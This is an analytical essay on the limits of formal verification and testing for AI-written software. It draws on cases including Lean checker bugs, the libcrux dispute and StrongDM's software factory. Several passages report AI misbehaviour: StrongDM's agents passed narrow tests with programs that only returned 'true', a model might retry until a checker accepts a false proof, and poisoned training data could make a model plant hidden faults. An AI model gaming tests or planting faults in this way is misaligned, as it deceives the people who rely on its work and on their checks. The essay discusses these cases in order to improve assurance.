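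For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checks on such a saved file. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that this isolated the checkers from any malicious code in the original Lean files. Hulin's error could not have been exploited in such a check, because it needed a malicious program in the same process, but the Collatz error could have been, because the invalid definition survives in the saved file.

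### A public arena of false proofs

Lean's developers also run an online arena where anyone can submit a checker. The arena tests each checker on valid proofs, which it should accept, and false ones, which it should reject, and counts separately the tests a checker declines. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* gives the results for an experimental variant of nanoda that skips some comparisons to save time. The variant rejected all 49 false proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones.

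The developers of sonanoda say that it isn't meant for serious use, despite its perfect score on soundness. They are right to be careful, because the 49 false proofs are a finite test suite, and no such suite can show that a checker is sound, for the reason given in the first section. The rule of three doesn't help either, because nobody drew the false proofs at random from those that a dishonest agent might write.

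The arena is more useful for spreading what people learn from each error. Once somebody adds a false proof that one checker accepted, the arena tests every other checker on it too. This works well against copied errors like the one in lean4lean. The arena gives less protection against a new kind of attack, because nobody can add a test for an error that nobody has found. To keep it a severe test, developers would have to pay people, or run strong models, to keep writing new kinds of false proof.

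### Checkers with their own proofs

One can also prove that a checker is sound. Mario Carneiro, who wrote lean4lean, has proved parts of it correct and found one soundness error while doing so. lean4lean also had the Collatz error, so the proved parts presumably didn't include its handling of nested data types. An earlier soundness proof for Lean's logic had already stopped applying directly when Lean added these types, but the Lean team attributes the Collatz error to the program, not the logic.

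Mint names con-leche and con-ron as the two formally proved checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Such a checker needn't be slow. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that con-leche accepted the proof in about three and a quarter minutes, compared with nearly 28 minutes for nanoda.

But some program has to check the proof that con-leche is sound, and that program may have errors too. If a third checker verifies it, the third may also have errors. A soundness proof for a checker of the full logic must also assume something that the logic itself can't prove, because by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

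In practice the regress is less troubling than it sounds. Con-leche would accept a false theorem only if it had an error and the program that checked its soundness proof had another error that made it accept a faulty step. That would take a considerable coincidence if whoever wrote the soundness proof wasn't trying to exploit such an error. The coincidence is less unlikely if a model wrote the proof and kept trying until a checker accepted it, and then it makes sense to run the proof through several unrelated checkers.

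For large verifiers such as Boogie, proving the whole program sound is mostly infeasible. Losavio and colleagues point out that existing proofs about such tools often cover the translation method and not the code that implements it. Developers can instead have the verifier produce a *certificate* on each run, which a separate checker uses to confirm that the translation was correct for that particular program. Researchers have done this for Boogie's generation of formulas. An error in the verifier then does harm only if the certificate checker misses it. Users must still trust the solver unless it also provides a proof.

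As of 22 November 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Before it considers awarding its million-dollar prize, the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The wait gives people another chance to find errors. Anyone who finds another one in a checker can recheck the 17 million lines with the corrected version.

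## Failures of verified software outside its proof

Verified software can fail even when its theorem is true and every proof checker is right, because the theorem doesn't cover everything that can go wrong.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tried to break lean-zip, a compression library that Claude had written and verified in Lean. He describes the attempt in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to another copy of Claude, because it might have given up early if it had known that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known errors in zlib.

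The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two other errors:

- Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every Lean program needs in order to run, could overflow. To store n bytes, it reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. It calculates this with 64-bit numbers, so for n = 2^64 − 1 the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reads a file into a space of 23 bytes as if there were room for n. A ZIP file of 156 bytes with a false size in its header is enough to trigger this.
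- Lean-zip's archive reader took the size of a compressed file from the header and asked for that much memory, without comparing it with the length of the actual file. A tiny file that claimed to contain several exabytes crashed the program. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first.

Gopinathan writes that his preparations left only verified code, but he later explains that nobody had proved any theorems about the archive reader.

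If 105,823,818 random tests had all passed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 35 million. We can't apply this limit to the verified part of lean-zip, because the runs also covered the unverified archive readers and Gopinathan gives no separate count. The fuzzers built new inputs by altering earlier ones that had reached new code, so the inputs were neither independent nor similar to the files people compress. The tools he lists detect crashes and memory errors, so a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes without crashing could have passed.

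The fuzzing was a severe test for memory errors, though. Fuzzers try much stranger files than most users do, and these fuzzers found the overflow in the runtime, which shows they could detect one. But much of the clean result is due to the Lean language, which prevents most memory errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem about the program. The fuzzing hardly tested lean-zip's main theorem, which is that decompression gives back the original data.

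### A verified compiler

The fuzzing would have been more informative if Gopinathan had run the same fuzzers on an ordinary compression library for comparison. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) had made such a comparison for compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result, which makes them suitable for differential testing. In three years they reported more than 325 errors, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

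One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's meaning. Csmith found two groups of translation errors in it:

- Six were in the unverified code that processes the C text before the proved stages begin. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but CompCert's output made it false.
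- Two came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on a 16-bit field. CompCert therefore produced instructions with values such as −44,432, although the field holds nothing below −32,768. The next program in the chain, the assembler, rejected them.

CompCert's main developer responded to the six errors partly by extending the proof to some of the code that had caused them. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, and by early 2011 they could find no mistranslations in its development version. Two later versions each translated another million random programs without a detected error.

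The same tool had found 49 errors in GCC's machine-independent optimisation stages and 75 in LLVM's, but none in CompCert's corresponding stages. A search that finds so many errors in similar programs has a fairly high q, so finding none in CompCert's stages is strong evidence that they are correct. The evidence doesn't extend to floating-point arithmetic, recursion or dynamic memory, because Csmith didn't generate programs that used them.

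No two unrelated compilers ever gave the same wrong output in these tests, unlike the program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because most compiler errors are in stages that work on an internal form of the program, which differs a lot between compilers.

### Three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. They found 16 errors by reading the code, running it with simulated network and disk faults, and checking whether errors from one system, or from unverified systems, also occurred in the others.

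Eleven of the bugs were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server treated a single read from the network as a client's whole request, and could crash when it received only part of one. A client could also hide a second command inside the name of a data item, which made the server give wrong answers to later requests. Chapar's servers were written for a reliable network. When the network delivered a message twice, a server could overwrite a newer value with an older one.

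Three errors were in the verification tools. Two of these could make IronFleet's tools report an incorrect program as verified, one when the operating system sent a signal at the wrong moment. The last two errors were in specifications. IronFleet's specification, for example, didn't require the system to carry out each request only once.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and found no errors in the protocols themselves, although even mature unverified systems have many. They didn't look for errors in the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, so we can't conclude that those are reliable. But the code in which they did find errors typically had only a few hundred lines, so testing it is manageable. The testing tools they built could detect 13 of the 16 errors.

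### Cedar

The developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may access what, planned from the start to combine proofs with tests. Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *How We Built Cedar* that the team wrote the system twice, first as a simple model about which they proved theorems, and again as the fast Rust program that customers use, which has no such proofs. The team runs both versions on random inputs and compares their outputs.

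The proofs exposed four errors in the part of Cedar that checks rules for mistakes before use. Differential testing and property-based testing exposed 21 more in various parts. Comparing the model with the Rust program can't reveal a design mistake they share, because they agree on every input, but an attempted proof will fail. Tests are needed to find where the Rust program departs from a correct model, because the theorems about the model remain true regardless.

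### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptography, publishes the libcrux library. Signal uses libcrux's implementation of ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Cryspen's developers write the newer code in Rust and the specifications and proofs in F*, a language for writing verified programs.

On 5 February 2026 Symbolic Software, a company that sells security audits, published five new vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He argued that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that the project documents which modules are verified, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". In his experience, errors appear in the code around the proved part. His main example was HACL*, an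 older library with 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more commonly found errors in the connecting code.

The critics answered the same day with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (CE Labs is Cryspen), which describes three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM.

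One specification contained a wrong constant. A step of ML-KEM takes a d-bit number x and calculates 3,329 × x / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can round this way by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder. The specification should have added 2^(d−1), which is half of 2^d, but it added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and belongs in the reverse calculation. For d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 1,664 / 2 = 832 instead of 0.

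Symbolic Software claims that the specification is wrong on every input for d = 1, 4, 5, 10 and 11. This is true for 1, 4, 5 and 10. For d = 11, the constant is too large by 1,664 − 1,024 = 640, which is less than the divisor of 2,048, so it changes the result for only 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

ML-KEM stores polynomials in two forms, one of which makes multiplication faster. The specification for encryption left out a conversion between them, so it added a polynomial in one form to polynomials in the other. The result is meaningless, like adding a list of a sound's frequencies to the sound wave itself.

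The remaining error was a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, fit in one bit. A developer had apparently copied it from the one-bit case without changing the number of bits.

In both specification errors, the Rust program was correct, so an attempt to prove that it met the specification would have failed and exposed the error. But the build settings made F* accept these proofs unchecked, which is called *admitting* them. The settings also admitted the false lemma by default, because its module was on a list of slow modules. Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned checking on for that list, yet Cryspen's documentation marked the module as verified for correctness.

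Bhargavan had written that all the code must pass verification again before developers merge any change. He and his critics could both be right if the automatic check ran with the default settings, but the check would then have accepted the false lemma every time. His claim that nobody had found errors in the verified code is defensible if "code" means the program that people run. That reading doesn't excuse the documentation, because users who read that a module is verified will assume that somebody checked the proof.

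In *Verification Theatre*, a paper from Symbolic Software, Kobeissi (2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Besides the three errors above, one more was in the specifications, where a wrong description of multiplication made some axioms behind the proofs for a signature scheme false, and false axioms can be used to prove false theorems.

The other nine were in unverified code. One caused decryption failures in Signal. Bhargavan acknowledges introducing what appears to be the same error, in code that his test machines never ran. Another was a 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library then reused numbers that must never repeat under the same key, which can let an attacker read or forge messages. Two more made the signature scheme depart from its official standard, and Symbolic Software (2026) reports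 that Cryspen had fixed both by early March.

Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) describes further errors in Cryspen's software for secure web connections. One function rejected about three quarters of valid signatures. A signature contains two 32-byte numbers, and the usual format adds a zero byte to any number whose first bit is 1. The function accepted only numbers of exactly 32 bytes, so it rejected a signature unless both first bits were 0, which happens about a quarter of the time. Testing five random valid signatures would have had a 99.9% chance of exposing the error. Another program, Bertie, had been the subject of verification research, but its client never checked whether a server's certificate was genuine, so an attacker could impersonate any server.

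The two sides also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen closed four proposed fixes, blocked its account, called the disclosures irresponsible, and later applied the fixes without credit. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively with the developers and be patient while they investigate. At least one notice, Wiz's copy of the hpke-rs advisory (*GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf*), credits Kobeissi as the first to report the counter error. None of this affects the technical claims, which anyone can check because the files are public.

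Cryspen also warned in its *libcrux 0.0.4* documentation that the library was in pre-release and asked people to get in touch before using it in production. Symbolic Software objects that the company was still promoting its libraries for production use at Signal and Google.

Independent testing provides some evidence that libcrux's ML-KEM program works. *Roughly one in twelve* compared it with four other implementations in about 181 million calls and found no disagreement involving libcrux. The comparison used C code that Cryspen's tools generate from the Rust, and the F* proofs don't cover that C code. But the seven test programs ran for only three minutes each, and the comparison would miss an error if the developers of all five libraries had misread the standard in the same way.

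Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptography library and found the same types of failure. The projects differed in how clearly they documented what the proofs covered and in whether they ran the proofs automatically.

### Where the failures were

These failures came from wrong specifications, unverified parts of the system, or faults in the trusted base. In this table, the trusted base includes only tools, hardware and assumptions about them, because the system's own unverified code has a separate column.

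| System | Wrong specification | Unverified part | Trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean-zip | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CompCert (mistranslations only) | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Three distributed systems | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi's count) | 2 | 9 | 2 |

For libcrux, the trusted base includes the false axioms and the build that accepted a false lemma. Of the 39 failures, 27 were in unverified parts. None of the failures involved a program violating a theorem whose proof a working checker had accepted. The proportions depend heavily on where people looked, so we can't use them to estimate how likely each kind of failure is in other software.

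None of the 39 involved a *vacuous* specification, one that every program meets. The Rust check that examined no inputs is an example, but such specifications rarely cause visible failures because they only leave errors undetected.

### When a model writes the specification

If a language model writes both the program and the specification, a wrong specification is a bigger worry, because nobody may have stated the intended property independently. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models write specifications, using Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks they introduced and Amrollahi and colleagues later used. They compared each model's specifications with ones that people had checked, partly by testing whether the model's specifications accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote a correct program for 61.4% of the tasks at the first attempt,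 but a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong for only 51.0%.

Newer models probably do better, but the mismatches that Buzzard found in OpenAI's October theorems suggest that the problem hasn't gone away.

Testers can look for weak specifications with *mutation testing*. They take a program that meets the specification, make a small change that alters its behaviour, and run the verifier again. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification doesn't rule out the altered behaviour.

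Suppose a function should return the largest item in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every item. A version that adds 1 to the result still passes. That version fails if the tester also requires the result to be one of the items. A vacuous specification accepts every mutated program, so a single mutation is enough to expose it.

Somebody still has to decide whether a surviving mutation matters. If a program sorts people by age, its user may not care about the order of two people of the same age.

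Mutation testing also can't find a specification that requires exactly the wrong thing. Cryspen's specification with the wrong constant allowed only one result for each input, so it would have rejected any program that gave a different result, including the correct one. Running the specification on inputs with known answers would have exposed the error. For d = 1, 4, 5 or 10, the input 0 is enough. If a model misreads the request and builds the same mistake into the program and the specification, the proof succeeds and every mutation fails as it should. Finding that mistake takes an example or a description from someone who knows what the user wanted.

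### Proof as a social process

Long before models wrote specifications, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis doubted that proofs could make people trust programs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, simplified it, generalised it and used the result elsewhere, rather than because somebody has derived it in formal logic. This process tends to reveal mistakes. In their view, proofs about programs never go through it because nobody reads such long and dull proofs. They also expected the specification of a real system to be about as long and complicated as the program.

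De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote of formal deductions that "for almost all theorems no such deduction ever took place or ever will". Dijkstra called their paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". A better reply is that a machine can check the steps that nobody wants to read, and this now takes much less work than it once did. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, starts from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's passage and reports that he wrote computer-checked proofs for four of his own papers, spending a few weeks on the proofs for each. The rest of the work on the four papers took about a year. He proved all the theorems in one paper in Lean and then again in HOL Light.

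The Riemann proof is evidence against De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's claim that people won't believe a proof nobody has read. The proof had 17 million lines, and people accepted it within days. A social process still took place, but it dealt with the statement, the definitions and the checkers.

Their argument is stronger for specifications. Cryspen's two incorrect specifications for ML-KEM were in public files from August 2024 to February 2026, and Symbolic Software found them with little more than a careful reading. No checker can replace that reading, because a checker takes the specification as given.

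### Programs as physical causes

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988):

1. A proof draws conclusions about abstract objects from definitions and axioms.
2. A running program is a physical process in a machine.
3. Only observation can tell us whether the machine behaves as the axioms assume, and observation can't make this certain.
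4. So no proof can make it certain how a running program will behave.

Fetzer accepted that a proof can be conclusive about an abstract machine. Ten computer scientists, including Leveson, still wrote to the journal that he had misrepresented their field and that the journal should never have published his article. They said that people who verify programs don't claim certainty about physical machines. The logician Jon Barwise replied more calmly in 1989 that all applied mathematics has this gap between a model and the physical thing it describes. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about a model, and has to find out by other means whether the model fits the bridge.

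Fetzer's conclusion is right, and the overflow in Lean's runtime is a good example. In mathematics, n + 24 is always larger than n, but on the machine the sum overflowed to 23. However, his argument applies to every program and every machine, so it can't help anyone judge how much to worry about a particular one. None of the 39 failures came from faulty hardware, and most came from code that people could have verified but hadn't.

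Tests on the real machine help address the gap that Fetzer describes, because each run depends on the compiler, the runtime and the hardware as well as the program. If the tests meet the conditions for the rule of three, its upper bound on the failure rate applies to the whole physical system. That bound is never zero, whereas a proof can rule out failure on every input, provided the machine behaves as the axioms assume.

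## What evidence to require before accepting AI-written systems

Tests and proofs leave some doubt about a running system, so anyone who accepts the system has to decide how much doubt to tolerate and how much to spend on reducing it.

### Requiring a proof wherever possible

The strictest policy is to require a proof whenever someone can state precisely what a program should do. De Moura argues that cost was always the obstacle and that AI is removing it. He thinks certification of aircraft and medical software could take weeks instead of years once the AI that writes a program also proves it correct.

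Engineers would then spend much of their time on specifications. As a shortcut, De Moura suggests using a slow program that is obviously right as the specification for a fast one. To specify a route planner, for example, an engineer can write a program that tries every route and picks the shortest. The AI then writes a fast planner and proves that it always finds a route of the same length. The slow program might take centuries on a real map, but the proof doesn't require running it.

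De Moura also gives an example of a fault that tests miss. An AI rewrites a library for secure connections, and the new version's running time depends slightly on the secret key, so an attacker could work out the key by measuring the time. All the tests pass because the output is right. He says that a proof of constant running time would catch this instantly. Somebody would have to think of requiring constant time, though, because a proof that the output is right would succeed despite the fault.

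Amrollahi and colleagues make the narrower claim that the benchmarks used to rank coding models should include proofs. They deny that every program can or should be verified today. Some of their arguments don't apply to ordinary software. For example, they answer the objection that specifications cost too much by saying that a benchmark's specification can be used to judge every later model. A company that specifies its own payroll program can't reuse the specification this way unless it often has an AI rewrite the program.

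Their six specifications of old errors have a median length of only 28 lines, which is encouraging. But they picked these six from about 20 attempts, and left out some whose assumptions didn't hold for the surrounding code. Each specification also covers only the property that the error violated, so the one for derangements would accept a function that rejects every candidate.

Some advocates of proof have a commercial interest in it. Metz reports in the *New York Times* that Clark Barrett, one of Amrollahi's co-authors, now co-leads &Truth, a start-up building AI to verify software. This interest doesn't make their arguments wrong, but buyers should still ask for results on software similar to their own.

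The main weakness of the policy is that it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. A script that renames holiday photos can be specified well enough to prove it correct, but hardly anyone should spend the effort to write the specification and the proof.

### Matching the evidence to the harm

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that nobody can accept a hypothesis without making a value judgment. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

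Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments by reporting how probable a hypothesis is and letting others decide what to do, because reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is right, which also requires a value judgment.

For software, the objection seems partly right. The same library may be used in a photo album and in a pacemaker, and its developers can't know how much harm a failure would do to each user. They should therefore publish their evidence and let users decide whether it is enough. But the developers still have to decide how thoroughly to check the assumptions behind their figures, such as whether the test inputs resemble real ones, and that depends on how serious they think a failure would be. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, similarly concludes that people who advise policy makers can't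 avoid value judgments in practice.

Rudner gave no formula, but one follows from standard decision theory. Let p be the probability that a program still has a serious fault, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of the next check.

1. Without the check, the expected loss is pL.
2. Even a perfect check can't save more than that. So if pL is less than c, no further check at that price is worthwhile.
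3. A real check finds the fault only with some probability q, so it saves qpL on average.
4. The check is therefore worth its cost if p is greater than c / (qL).

Take a script that compiles a monthly sales report, and the control software of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein. Suppose that a fault in the script would cost $400 of somebody's time. A fault in the pump software would cost $100 million on average, counting the harm to patients and a recall. All the figures in this table are invented:

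| System and next check | Cost c | Chance q of finding a fault | Worth doing if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script: an hour of human review | $80 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Script: tests by a second model | $0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25% |
| Pump: formal proof | $300,000 | 0.9 | 0.33% |
| Pump: further independent review | $60,000 | 0.5 | 0.12% |

If the script has a 5% chance of being faulty, the second model's tests are easily worth 50 cents, but the human review isn't worth $80. If the pump software has a 1% chance of being faulty, the proof is worth its cost. Once the proof has succeeded, that chance drops to about 0.1%, so the further review is no longer worthwhile.

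The decision depends on the ratio of c to L, which brings the two policies closer together. If AI makes proofs as cheap as de Moura expects, the rule will justify them for more programs, though probably not for the holiday photos. The rule also supports verifying cryptography, core libraries, databases and compilers first, as he wants. A fault in any of these affects everyone who relies on it, so L is very large, and a single proof benefits all those users. Even the sales script deserves more care if 100,000 companies run copies of it, because one fault could then cost $40 million.

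Deciding to stop checking a system is different from deciding to use it. Suppose the only available check of the pump software costs $60,000 and finds 1% of faults. The check would save $10,000 on average, so it isn't worth buying. But the expected loss from using the software is still $1 million, so the hospital should keep the old pump unless the new software is worth more than that.

The result also depends on whose losses count. If the maker's contract excludes liability for harm to patients, the maker may count only the cost of the recall, perhaps $20 million. The proof is then worth buying only if p is above 1.7%, so a maker who estimates p at 1% will skip it. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to the maker.

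### Listing the doubts

For a complicated system, p combines many separate doubts, and a single guess at p hides them. An *assurance case* sets them out. It breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the smaller claims together support the larger one. Since 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration has recommended that makers of infusion pumps submit one.

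Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who also worked on the proof about pairs of reactor protection systems, have developed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0. They call a doubt that would undermine the case a *defeater*. Whoever writes the case must search for defeaters and either answer each one or record it as a residual doubt, with reasons for thinking the risk is small enough.

Suppose that an AI has written the pump software and proved that it never delivers more than the dose limit. Part of the case might look like this:

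| Doubt | Answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The dose limit in the specification uses the wrong unit | Pharmacists compare it with real prescriptions | A misunderstanding they all share |
| The proof checker has an error | An unrelated checker also accepts the proof | Errors in both that one proof exploits |
| The pump runs a different version of the program | Two teams build it separately and get identical files | A fault in tools that both teams used |
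| One key press registers twice, so 5 becomes 55 | Tests on real keypads, and a screen that asks the nurse to confirm | A nurse who confirms without reading |

The proof resolves none of these doubts, and three of the four answers don't involve proof. An assurance case makes this clear to a buyer who might otherwise see only the word "verified". It would also have helped with libcrux, whose documentation described a module as verified although one of its lemmas had never been checked by the build.

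An assurance case can also become paperwork that leaves known doubts unanswered. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the company preparing the aircraft's safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet had presented the work as complete.

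A language model can write a long and convincing case in minutes, so the length of a case is now weak evidence of the care behind it. Somebody other than the maker should look for doubts the case leaves out, perhaps with a different model. Even then, finding no further doubts corroborates but does not prove that the list of doubts is complete.

### Whether it matters that an AI wrote the code

One reason to be stricter with AI-written code is its volume. De Moura cites reports from Google and Microsoft that AI writes 25% to 30% of their new code. A careful reviewer who read 400 lines an hour would need more than six working weeks to read the 100,000 lines of Carlini's C compiler, about three times as long as the agents took to write it. People who fall behind tend to skim, or to accept every change unread, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has said he does for code that doesn't matter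 much to him.

The other reasons concern tests. An agent may have fitted its code to the tests, and if the same model wrote both, the code and the tests may share mistakes. Somebody who can tamper with a model's training data could also make it plant faults that the usual tests don't trigger. Random tests would almost never trigger a fault that occurs only for one particular 64-bit number, but a proof covers every 64-bit number, so it excludes the fault as long as the specification forbids what the fault does.

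But people have long accepted human-written code on weak evidence. Heartbleed, a human programmer's error in the encryption library OpenSSL, went undetected through two years of code review and exposed the private data of millions of users. A sound checker also gives the same guarantee whether a human or an AI wrote the program.

People should tolerate the same risk from AI-written programs as from human-written ones, since a fault does the same harm whoever wrote it. But the same evidence may leave different levels of risk. Suppose that a fifth of all programs are faulty before testing, whoever wrote them. A test suite catches 90% of the faulty programs that people write, but only 30% of the faulty ones from an agent that worked towards passing it. A program that passes then has a 2.4% chance of being faulty if a person wrote it and a 15% chance if the agent did. A buyer who tolerates a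 3% risk can accept the human-written program but needs more evidence for the agent's.

A sound proof removes the difference, provided the agent didn't also write the specification. De Moura adds that the company selling the AI shouldn't also supply the verification, because it would have a conflict of interest. The conflict matters less if anyone can run the checker, but his advice is sensible for anything a checker can't verify.

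### What existing standards accept

Regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a standard from 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. It sorts software into five levels according to the worst effect of a failure. Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. Level D has 26, and level E, where a failure doesn't affect safety, has none. This applies Rudner's principle, although nobody derived the number of objectives from an expected loss.

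At level A, the tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. For the decision "A and (B or C)", four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

| A | B | C | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true |
| false | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | false |
| true | false | true | true |

The first two rows differ only in A, the first and third only in B, and the last two only in C. This requirement is demanding for a large program, but it doesn't make the tests exhaustive. If the programmer wrote "A and exactly one of B and C" by mistake, the program would pass all four tests and meet the requirement, but it would fail when all three conditions are true.

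The DO-333 supplement lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. They have to justify the method and its assumptions, and still run tests on the real computer. Those tests cover part of what a proof leaves out, such as faults in the compiler.

DO-178C applies to a program regardless of what wrote it. If a tool replaces one of the required steps and nobody verifies its output, the developers have to qualify the tool itself. That would be very hard for a language model, so in practice they would have to verify AI-written code as thoroughly as human code. The standard also requires some checks to be independent of the author. It was written with people in mind and doesn't settle whether a second copy of the same model counts as independent. A second copy shouldn't count, because it could easily share the first one's mistakes.

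IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels of its own. It also allows developers to rely on a component that is *proven in use*, meaning that it has run for long enough in similar conditions, with few enough failures and a reliable way of recording them. For a system that works continuously, the strictest level allows fewer than 10^-8 dangerous failures an hour. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone takes 300 million hours without such a failure. The lowest level allows fewer than 10^-5 an hour, and showing that takes 300,000 hours, or about two weeks with a thousand devices running at once.

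A newly generated program has no such record. If an agent ports an old component to another language, as in Sumner's port of Bun, the old version's record doesn't apply to the new one. A company that has an AI rewrite a component every month may never build up a record for it.

There is still little guidance specific to AI-generated code. The Linux kernel's recent guidance on AI coding assistants makes a human responsible for reviewing all such code before submitting it, but doesn't specify what evidence the reviewer needs. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* claims that no regulatory framework addresses software that no human has reviewed. This is too strong for aircraft, since DO-178C requires its evidence regardless of who or what wrote the software, but it seems fair for most commercial software.

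### StrongDM and code that no human reads

StrongDM makes software that controls who can use which of a customer's systems. In July 2025 it set up a team of three to see how far coding agents could get without human programmers. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, says two of the team's rules are that people must not write code and must not review it. He also suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer.

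The agents soon learned to pass narrow tests with programs that only returned "true". McCarthy's team responded with *scenarios*, which describe from start to finish what a user wants to do. The team often keeps these outside the code, where the agents can't rewrite them. A language model judges each attempt, and the team measures *satisfaction*, the share of attempts that would probably satisfy the user.

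The team also had agents build working imitations of Okta, Slack, Jira and three Google services, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the team aimed to make the imitations fully compatible with the popular public programming libraries for the real services. Compatibility is a good check because other people wrote those libraries, but it misses any behaviour that the libraries don't use.

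The 3/n limit requires fresh tests. StrongDM kept its scenarios away from the agents, but Willison describes agents constantly running them against the software while still building it, so the limit doesn't apply. StrongDM could fix this by holding back some scenarios for the final version.

The judge is another weak point. If the software satisfies users 95% of the time, and the judge approves every success but also 80% of the failures, the measured satisfaction will be 99%. Stanford Law School warns that a model judging the work of a similar model may share its blind spots, in which case the judge is likely to miss the errors that matter most.

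Average satisfaction is also the wrong measure for access control, because an attacker looks for the one request in a million that is wrongly allowed. The property that matters, that nobody gets access without permission, is fairly easy to state formally, and Amazon's developers proved theorems of this kind about Cedar. StrongDM therefore works in an area where errors are serious and specifications are feasible, which is where proof is most useful. It could probably afford some proofs, since Philipp's for two encryption schemes and an SSH prototype cost €150 in model fees, far less than McCarthy wants each engineer to spend in a day.

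StrongDM's software may still be good. Human review misses a great deal, and running thousands of realistic scenarios an hour may well find more errors than a tired reviewer would. But McCarthy's post gives no satisfaction scores or failure rates, so customers can't tell how good the software is. Stanford Law School points out that customers also have no accepted way to judge such a score, and that the usual contracts exclude most liability. It suggests that a confident vendor could offer a warranty tied to its satisfaction scores. The vendor would then bear some of the loss if the software failed, and so would have a reason to gather the right amount of evidence.

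### Systems that act in the physical world

The specification of a sorting program only has to mention its input and output. For an AI that drives a car or runs a power grid, what matters is the effect on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed that developers of powerful AI systems should have to give a quantitative guarantee about such effects. It would have three parts:

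- a *world model*, which describes mathematically what could happen after each action of the system;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable outcomes in terms of that model;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

They argue that tests alone can't provide this. They say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Even that conclusion is generous, because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. The inference also fails if other drivers start driving more aggressively around such cars.

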